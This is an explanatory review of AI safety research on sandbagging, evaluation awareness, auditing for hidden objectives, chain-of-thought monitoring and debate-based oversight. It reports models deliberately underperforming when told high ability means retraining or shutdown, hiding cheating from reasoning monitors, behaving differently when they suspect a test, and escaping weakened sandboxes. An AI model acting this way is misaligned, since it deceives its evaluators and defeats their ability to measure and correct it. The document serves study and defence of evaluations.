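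Knowing more about how concealment works inside a model might help evaluators find it without demonstrations. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) offers an explanation meant to help auditors, but warns that a bad actor could use it to train sandbagging that resists auditing.

Jang and colleagues also looked for exploration hacking in frontier models that nobody had trained to do it. In one experiment, the researchers told the models that they were in training and would be retrained or shut down if they showed high ability. When the instructions gave the most help, including a strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. When the models were told only that they were in training, exploration hacking was rare.

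In another experiment, 12 models could find similar information in files. An AI judge classified 23% of the responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the full information and 18% when they contained the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't explore this strategy spontaneously, since many reasoned about their situation without acting on it. But 18% is a substantial rate for models given neutral instructions, even if researchers had planted the files. It suggests that finding such information in a document might be enough to lead a model to hide its abilities.

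A model that plans to underperform may have difficulty doing so on some tasks. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that stated in their reasoning that they intended to underperform, then wrote correct code anyway. It recommends tests with structured answers, such as code, over multiple-choice questions. Jang and colleagues' coding model shows that this protection isn't permanent, because it wrote code that ran without errors but had bugs that made it fail the tests.

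### Checks on GPT-5 and Claude

Evaluators have also checked frontier models directly for sandbagging, mostly by reading their reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which is useful evidence that the method works, because GPT-5 evidently didn't keep everything incriminating out of its reasoning.

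METR's other research suggests that such a review might miss simple sandbagging, like getting a fact wrong on purpose. In experiments where models could use a clue to solve an otherwise infeasible problem, their reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the clue if they needed to reason in writing to do so. Complicated sandbagging should therefore be visible, but simple sandbagging might take no written reasoning at all.

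METR also had OpenAI complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Outsiders can't assess this evidence. METR's Lucas Sato said in an online comment that the material removed from the public report included details of the checklist and some longer extracts from GPT-5's reasoning, but that the removals didn't affect the conclusions. For its later assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

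In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) describes what it calls a lightweight check, which thezvi quotes. Anthropic drew 1,000 random transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities in the finished model, two partly trained versions and a "helpful-only" version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher reviewed those it flagged as suspicious. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. It also examined tests on which scores had dropped a lot during training and found no cause for concern.

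If the grader had missed nothing, the rule of three would put the rate of explicit sandbagging below about 0.3%, based on 1,000 clean transcripts. But that limit applies to all four versions combined, and only to sandbagging that is visible in the transcript. Anthropic acknowledged that subtle sandbagging could easily escape this kind of check if the model didn't put it into words. Cedar would probably have passed the check, since people who spent far longer on each model found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

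Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also included a section on possible sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. That finding is about the model's behaviour in general and doesn't establish that its scores on dangerous tasks reflect its full ability.

Thezvi thinks the best defence against sandbagging is to compare dangerous abilities with harmless ones that depend on similar knowledge. A model that does very well at ordinary biology but very badly on questions about pathogens should make evaluators suspicious. The comparison takes little extra work because companies already run both kinds of test, and it could catch a model like Oak, which underperformed in only one area. It would be less likely to catch Cedar, which scored low on most of the tests.

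## Evidence that models recognise tests

Cedar and Oak underperformed because a red team had built them to. A frontier model would have to recognise tests before it could hold back only on dangerous ones, or behave well only while evaluators were watching. Models have become good at recognising tests when asked to. They may not consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks, though, and a model that spots nearly every test might still behave the same way in tests as in real use.

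### Telling a test from real use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from benchmarks and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models whether each transcript came from an evaluation.

Answers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, and the best model score on agent transcripts was 0.95. Models were also much better than chance at identifying what a test was meant to measure.

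In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models similar questions about 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest model outscored its older ones. Google's score rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 0.83 on Needham's transcripts, so results from the two sets aren't comparable, and gains within one set are better evidence of progress. All the top scorers now have successors, which can probably do better.

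The result depends a good deal on the question. Li and colleagues wrote or collected 20 questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. The questions that worked best for one model could work badly for another, and using the same set for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. On two benchmarks made of practical tasks, GPT-5.4's answers nearly always identified a test when the question was where the tasks came from, but almost never did when it was about their motivation.

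Models also often mistake real use for a test. When Li and colleagues showed six models real coding sessions, the models labelled them evaluations in about half of their answers. The AUROC does not reflect these errors because it only compares transcripts with each other. The errors matter for safety because a model that always suspects a test would behave as well in real use as it does in tests, so its test results would be a fair guide to that behaviour.

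An average score is also a poor guide to the risk from a scheming model, because a model with a mediocre score could still be certain about one real situation in a thousand. It could behave well whenever it was unsure and wait for a situation that no evaluator could have staged, such as one where it could check thousands of details against the live internet.

### Recognising the format

Benchmark questions often have a recognisable style, so a model could score well at identifying tests without understanding anything about its situation. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested for this in 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On chat transcripts from Needham's collection, 24 of the models beat chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. Nayan and colleagues give the human score as 0.819, probably for chats alone. Instruction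 tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17. Making a model ten times larger raised them by only about 0.07.

Nayan and colleagues then used 5,733 prompts that separate format from purpose. Some looked like benchmark questions but came from real use, and others were tests written in a casual style. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance. It correctly labelled more than 90% of the tests that looked like benchmarks but almost none of the real requests in the same format.

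So these models had mostly learned what benchmarks look like. Li and colleagues didn't separate format from purpose in this way, so some of Claude Opus 4.6's 0.89 may also come from recognising the format. Models can still recognise tests that have the usual format, but the problem is easier to fix if they rely on format, because rewriting a question is easier than faking a whole situation.

On another set of questions, Nayan and colleagues found that even a neutral paraphrase significantly reduced the accuracy of 13 out of 36 models. Under heavier rewriting, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. Yet a probe trained on the models' internal activity still distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Rewriting may therefore leave a signal inside a model that could influence its behaviour, even if the model fails to identify tests when asked.

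### Suspicion that nobody asked for

In 2024, Anthropic asked Claude 3 Opus to find a particular sentence in a long text. The model found it and speculated that someone had inserted it as a joke or to test its attention. A year later, according to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on scheming tests. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being evaluated less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware of it.

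Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Sonnet 4.5 called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time. When an automated auditor pressed it to agree with some political views, the model replied that it thought it was being tested and would prefer that they be honest about it. Li and colleagues cite a different figure from the same system card, in which stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Rates like these depend so heavily on the choice of tests that comparing them across studies is nearly meaningless.

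Models can also mention testing less often while getting better at recognising it. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less often than its predecessor, but the UK AI Security Institute found it better at recognising tests when asked. Thezvi had predicted that stated awareness would peak when models could notice tests but hadn't yet stopped mentioning them. Later models don't fit that prediction so far. Anthropic found significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

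OpenAI's models show the same trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so, and concludes that future versions will always be aware unless OpenAI changes something. The increase in signs isn't enough to establish that conclusion. But in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so it may recognise a test without saying so.

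White-box methods give a rough idea of how often models recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic tried them on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and internal activity indicated awareness in about 29% of test transcripts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card. The true share may be higher. According to Kumari, Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that models may notice more tests than researchers believe and that its ways of measuring awareness weren't perfect.

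It makes a large difference whether the true share of tests recognised is 29% or 95%. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 of its tests, and assume the worst, that it would behave well in any test it recognised whatever it did elsewhere. Only the unrecognised tests then provide evidence about real use. Evaluators can apply the rule of three to the number of unrecognised tests without knowing which ones they are.

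| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still count | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 29% | 2,130 | 0.14% |
| 80% | 600 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 150 | 2% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |

If a model recognises 29% of its tests, evaluators could make up for the loss by running about 1.4 times as many, but at 99% they would need 100 times as many. These figures assume that the unrecognised tests resemble real use, which they may not if they are the simplest ones.

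### Changing what a model believes about its situation

The table describes a worst case, and researchers have tried to find out how far real models are from it. Comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't isn't enough, because a crude scenario might both make the model suspicious and make the right course obvious. Suspicion and good behaviour would then occur together without one causing the other. To test whether suspicion changes behaviour, researchers have to vary the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

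In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or failing a test on purpose. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test of their alignment. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it treated a scenario as a test and more common if it treated the scenario as real. They couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested accounted for part of the improvement.

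That method only reaches awareness that a model puts into words. Steering acts on the internal activity instead, and works like this:

1. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in whether they suggest a test or real use, run the model on both, and record its internal activity. The difference between the two recordings, averaged over the pairs, is a "direction" that should represent being in a test.
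2. They run the model on a safety test while subtracting some multiple of that direction from its activity.
3. They compare how often the model misbehaves with and without the subtraction. They also try random directions of the same size, because any disturbance might change a model's behaviour.

If misbehaviour increases with the test direction but not with random ones, awareness was probably holding it back.

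Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it believed it was in a test and to leave them out in real use. They chose this habit because it is harmless and easy to count. They also taught the model that a certain cue always meant a test. Steering made the model write code as it would in real use even when the cue was present. They had calculated the steering direction from the model before this training, so evaluators could use the method without knowing in advance what a model does differently in tests. It is harder to say whether the method works as well on a habit that a model has acquired by itself, because nobody knows the right answer to compare with.

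In 2025, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features that had grown stronger during training and represented concepts such as fake or suspicious content. The model then said it was being tested significantly less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. According to Transformer, it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models had without steering, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its better results.

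Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested made it modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from users and from the operator's system prompt, but had limited effects on its other behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness* reports a similar pattern in Mythos Preview, which cooperated more with misuse but showed little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Claude Opus 4.7 was a partial exception, because suppressing awareness raised deception more than in earlier models.

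### What steering results can show

If steering a model to suppress its awareness of being tested doesn't change its behaviour, the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the steering may have failed to remove the awareness. The steering may have used the wrong direction or been too weak, or the model may have stopped mentioning the test while still representing it internally. This last explanation may apply to Opus 4.6. In thezvi's reading of the results, steering reduced what the model said about testing but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. The limited effects on that model's deception are therefore weak evidence that its deception doesn't depend on awareness.

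A null result would mean more if researchers had confirmed with a separate measurement that awareness fell, and had shown that the same procedure works on a model like Hua's, where the right answer is known. It would still apply only to the behaviour they tested. A model that would misbehave only when it saw a large enough opportunity would still behave well in a minor scenario, even if it no longer suspected a test.

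Positive results also need careful interpretation. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites one study in which unrelated directions changed behaviour as much as those designed to suppress awareness, and another in which the suppressing directions overlapped with ones that represent the user's intent. Steering might therefore make a model less suspicious of the person it is talking to, which would explain why the increases in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were mainly in cooperation with misuse. Anthropic also raised the possibility that Opus 4.6 recognises misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, and that it might do the same in real use. If so, the steered model is more gullible than the one customers use, and its results exaggerate the danger.

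Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model safer. Nayan and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards "evaluation" raised its compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while steering it towards "deployment" lowered compliance by the same amount. Steering in random directions had no such effect. They also tested 35 open models with statements about their situation in the prompt. The models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average when given no statement, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Since opposite statements had nearly the same effect, the models may have reacted mostly to the hint that something was at stake.

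### What the model thinks the test is for

Some of these conflicting results make sense if models react to what they think a test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests that were especially likely to make it mention testing, and sampled 500 responses to each. In about a third of the responses, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Sometimes it thought the user was testing its ability, for instance to follow complicated instructions, and sometimes its limits, to see whether it would refuse.

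On the same requests, the model complied 57% of the time when its reasoning described a test of ability and 25% when it described a test of limits. To check the cause, Zhuang and Aranguri took responses that hadn't mentioned testing and inserted a sentence into the reasoning. Ten of the 11 sentences they tried had the predicted effect relative to a plain "The user is testing me." Compliance differed by 22 percentage points between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the model's ability to refuse. One passage of the paper reverses the directions, apparently because it confuses refusals with compliance, but the rest of the analysis is consistent. A second model, OLMo 3 32B, showed the same trends.

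This complicates claims that an intervention has suppressed some percentage of evaluation awareness. An intervention that mainly removes thoughts about ability tests could leave the thoughts that make the model refuse, and test results would still look too good. Steering did change the mixture of these thoughts in this study, but the size of the change is uncertain because the study used a narrow set of requests.

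The distinction may also explain a surprising result from OpenAI, which tracks "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how others will test or grade its behaviour. *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high metagaming rates obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that behaved well only to impress its examiners would be expected to do the reverse. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference is partly explained by what a model thinks the test is measuring. For example, a model warned that a path is blocked might try to get round the block if it thinks this is part of a puzzle, but obey the same warning on a real company's computers. In that case, the test would make the model look worse than it is.

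### How much behaviour depends on awareness

Anthropic usually replies to worries about test awareness by saying that it has had little effect on behaviour. It saw concerning hints of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, and a tendency to reason about how its outputs would be graded, but described the behavioural effects as "only modest". Even when steered to suppress its awareness, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Thezvi, usually a severe critic of Anthropic's system cards, agreed that awareness wasn't distorting Opus 4.6's results much yet.

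Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles, and that the model was not trying to fool anyone. The company accepted that this was still a problem for measurement, because it couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

The reply is convincing about the average behaviour of the models Anthropic has steered, so the worst case in the table is too pessimistic for those models. It is less convincing about rare, serious misbehaviour, because nobody has shown that steering removes unspoken awareness completely. The evidence for premise 3 is therefore uneven. Models clearly recognise many tests, and changing what they believe about the situation has changed their behaviour in experiments, but usually modestly and not always in the same direction.

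In more recent tests, Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop may well reflect rapid progress in alignment, but Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. It was one of the two models that most often did so, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Repeating the scenarios with test awareness suppressed would help to distinguish these explanations.

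Developers can run that experiment, but outside evaluators usually can't because they lack access to a model's internal activity. Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment, but it saw so much stated awareness of being tested that it thought the results provided little evidence either way. Better experiments would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model in February 2026 without one. Even if this awareness didn't change Opus 4.6's behaviour, it left the public without an independent opinion from Apollo.

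### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Kumari reports that Anthropic has started to build scenarios from real internal transcripts and run them on realistic infrastructure. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 came after those improvements and voiced more suspicion than other recent models. The added realism may still have helped, since the models had also become more capable and might have been even more suspicious without it. But the result suggests that realism has to keep improving just to stop suspicion from rising. In its own tests, OpenAI says, an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify, because better models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem too convenient. Realistic tests therefore become less useful as models improve, much as hard tests do, which adds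 to the work described in premise 2.

Evaluators can invent less of a test by starting from real conversations. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a genuine conversation, deleting the assistant's last reply and having the model under test write a new one, so that everything the model reads is authentic. Li and colleagues used this method to produce realistic transcripts and found that conversations begun with GPT or Gemini models still looked more test-like to every judge than those begun with Claude, even with the last nine messages replaced. Traces of the first model's style evidently survive, so Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one being tested. A company with its own traffic can do that easily, but an outside institute may not be able to.

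OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour made by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Internal traffic is a sensible source because developers use their strongest models internally first. But replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts on a computer, because as soon as it does something the original model didn't do, someone has to simulate the consequences. Ordinary traffic also contains few opportunities to do something catastrophic. Evaluators who want to know how a model would respond to one have to add it, and the model may recognise the test from that addition.

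In OpenAI's comparison with real use, models that did better in its tests of obeying warnings also tended to do better in production, so the tests could still rank models even though they got the rates wrong. That helps a company choose between two versions of a model, but it isn't enough to tell whether the better version is safe.

### Reading internal signals

Evaluators could use internal signals to identify tests the model recognised and give those less weight, instead of hiding the test. *Evaluation Awareness* treats Mythos Preview's behaviour in the 71% of transcripts without a signal as the more reliable evidence. That is sensible if the detector catches most cases of awareness. If it catches only half, the model was aware of being tested in 58% of the transcripts, including about four in ten of those without a signal.

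Nobody can measure the detector's error rate directly, because there is no independent record of what a model was aware of. Probes can also go wrong in the same way as the models they read. Nayan and colleagues cite Devbunova, who found that probes trained in the standard way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, mostly picked up the format of the prompt. Training them on examples that separated format from purpose recovered a genuine signal, so this fault seems fixable, though only the developer can fix it for closed models.

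Anthropic doesn't want to depend on any of these remedies, so it plans to maintain safety arguments that would hold even if models recognised every test. Kumari gives monitoring during real use as an example. Monitoring shows what a model does when the consequences are real, including in situations no tester thought of. But it can't inform the decision to start using the model, and the same risk report warns that models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe. A model that knew where monitoring was weak could misbehave only there.

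## Experiments in judging hidden aims and stronger systems

Even a model that never recognised it was being tested might have an aim that nobody had thought to test for. Looking for such aims is called auditing, and auditors start without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with the model. To find out how well auditing works, researchers plant an aim in a model and see whether people who don't know about it can find it. Judges face a different problem when models do work that the judges couldn't have done themselves, because they need some other way to tell good work from bad.

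### Four teams and a planted objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The experiment relies on a weakness in how companies train chatbots. A separate model, called a reward model, predicts how highly people would rate each answer, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot could end up giving high-scoring answers that serve the user badly.

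*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers planted a hidden aim in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes to a dangerous dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

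Marks and colleagues found that the model also acted on reward-model preferences it had read about but never practised satisfying. Separate habits wouldn't have extended to those preferences, so the researchers had good grounds for saying that the model had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about its objective or training. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried prompts that might reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and didn't find the objective.

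Four teams auditing one model is too small a sample to give a reliable success rate. But outside evaluators usually have about as much access as the fourth team, so its failure is a bad sign for them. The training data may also have made the task too easy for the other teams. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents, those that could search only the text from the first stage of training often entered "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. An aim that arose by accident would probably leave no document describing it.

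### Automated auditors

Human auditors are scarce, and a team that has learned what a model is hiding can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent to audit 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then trained every model not to confess. Some models, for example, quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

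The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Results of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A second AI that wrote opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
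| A second AI that set up conversations in which the model wrote the user's side | 53.2% |
| A second AI that wrote raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The two most successful methods take the model out of its usual role as an assistant by having it continue a document or play the user. A model that has learned not to confess as an assistant may still reveal its hidden behaviour this way. But continuing a document worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where it succeeded up to 87% of the time. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations, and their training had explicitly penalised confessions. The auditor succeeded with them only 22% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of these models a future frontier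 model would resemble.

The auditor also made poor use of its tools and evidence. In two-thirds of the runs where it could give models raw text without a second AI's help, it never did so. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only fitted the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features about programming competitions in one model with this behaviour, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably use its tools better.

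All 56 models had something hidden to find, so these results don't include a false-alarm rate. An auditor that always submits ten guesses would make ten false accusations against a model with nothing hidden. A confession isn't reliable evidence either. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model with no planted aim falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

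Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. A technique that fine-tunes a limited number of parameters worked on all seven, but that success rate excludes the six models whose behaviour was harder to see. The success rates in the table come from Llama models, which all showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

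Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release audit on models with and without a planted fault. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign ones. Five models are too few to establish error rates. An audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would have about a one in 20 chance of catching all three. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so the result doesn't show whether the audit would catch one that hid its sabotage.

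### Reading aims from internal activity

Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity represents, might reveal an aim that the model never mentions. One approach is to train a model to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Anthropic calls such models activation oracles and has used them to uncover knowledge that a model had learned to keep secret, but an auditor has to know what to ask them.

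Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produce a description without a question. They use two models that start as copies of the one under study:

1. One copy receives a list of numbers recording the model's activity at a single point in a text, and describes it in words.
2. The other copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
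3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

Anthropic explains that the second copy is needed because nobody knows what the activity encodes, so nobody can check the description directly. The researchers measure quality as 1 − E/E₀, where E is the reconstruction error and E₀ is the error from always guessing the average. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and theirs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

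A description can help with reconstruction even if it is partly false, so auditors need to confirm it in other ways. They did this when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers still in their original language.

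Finding the planted objective was harder. AI Beat (2026) reports that auditors with these descriptions identified it 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for auditors using other interpretability methods. If the audits were independent, running 20 would give a more than 90% chance of finding the objective at least once. But about 17 of the 20 reports would miss it, and someone would have to work out which reports were right.

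The descriptions also contain plain errors. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring points in the text. They could establish this by checking claims about the text against the text itself. Claims about a model's aims can't be checked this way, so the error rate for the claims auditors care about most is unknown.

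As with models built to sandbag, success in finding planted aims may not carry over to natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether it does for auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activity, which may make planted aims easier to find.

### What written reasoning adds

A model's chain of thought can show why it did something, which is often unclear from its actions alone. If an agent deletes a file, for example, its reasoning might show that it did so because the file seemed to be a duplicate, or to hide evidence of an earlier mistake.

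In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and many researchers from AI companies and other institutions described monitoring models' written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity. Models use this reasoning as working memory on hard problems, so a complicated harmful plan should leave traces in the text, as METR's experiments with clues suggest.

Developers who rely on those traces can remove them through training. If they penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2025 with a model that cheated on programming tasks. After too much of this training, the model hid its intentions and still cheated at a significant rate.

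Korbak and colleagues also described a less direct pressure, from training that rewards only final answers and so does nothing in particular to keep a model's reasoning readable.

The work on Opus 4.6 indicates how much written reasoning can leave out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, descriptions of the model's internal activity showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested in writing. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, however, its writing showed this awareness more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 points from each long response and apparently missed the relevant passages. Auditors therefore have reason to use both written reasoning and descriptions of internal activity.

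In Claude Mythos Preview, the same method found reasoning about grading that the model hadn't written down, which is further support for premise 3.

### Judging work the judge could not do

Even when a model has no hidden aims, somebody has to judge its work. Scalable oversight is the attempt to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. One method is decomposition, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as combining answers to easier subquestions. Another is critique, in which a second AI looks for faults in the answer. A third is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Its supporters hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it, so the judge only has to follow the exchange.

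Khan and colleagues got an encouraging early result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a passage that the judges couldn't see. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the passage correctly after a debate and 60% without one; weaker AI judges answered 76% and 48% correctly. But these judges lacked information more than ability, and a debater could help them by quoting the right sentence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage of debate weakens when judges can see the passage.

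Elasky and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the judge saw the whole problem but was worse at solving it. They used programming tasks and logic puzzles that a computer could mark. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%.

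Judges did better with debate than with only the proposer's defence in three of five pairings, and debate made no difference in the other two. In the Gemini pairing, it raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 14 points. Most of the gains came from judges recognising more wrong answers. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique would use less compute and work about as well. Elasky and colleagues don't know whether these results apply to work that a computer can't mark.

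People may need the help of debate more than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar technologies. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI argue for an assigned answer didn't help. The gain is substantial, but with only two answers to choose from, the judges finished not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

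Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall might also be due to chance. The best format seems to depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two AIs resolve their disagreement step by step instead of arguing. It beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judges but did about 3% worse than debate with stronger ones.

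In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap between judge and model grows. They measured the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. They considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. With a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debates, 13.5% in Mafia (a game about finding hidden traitors), 10.0% in spotting back doors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. Elasky and colleagues note that all of these rates fall as the overseen system gets stronger.

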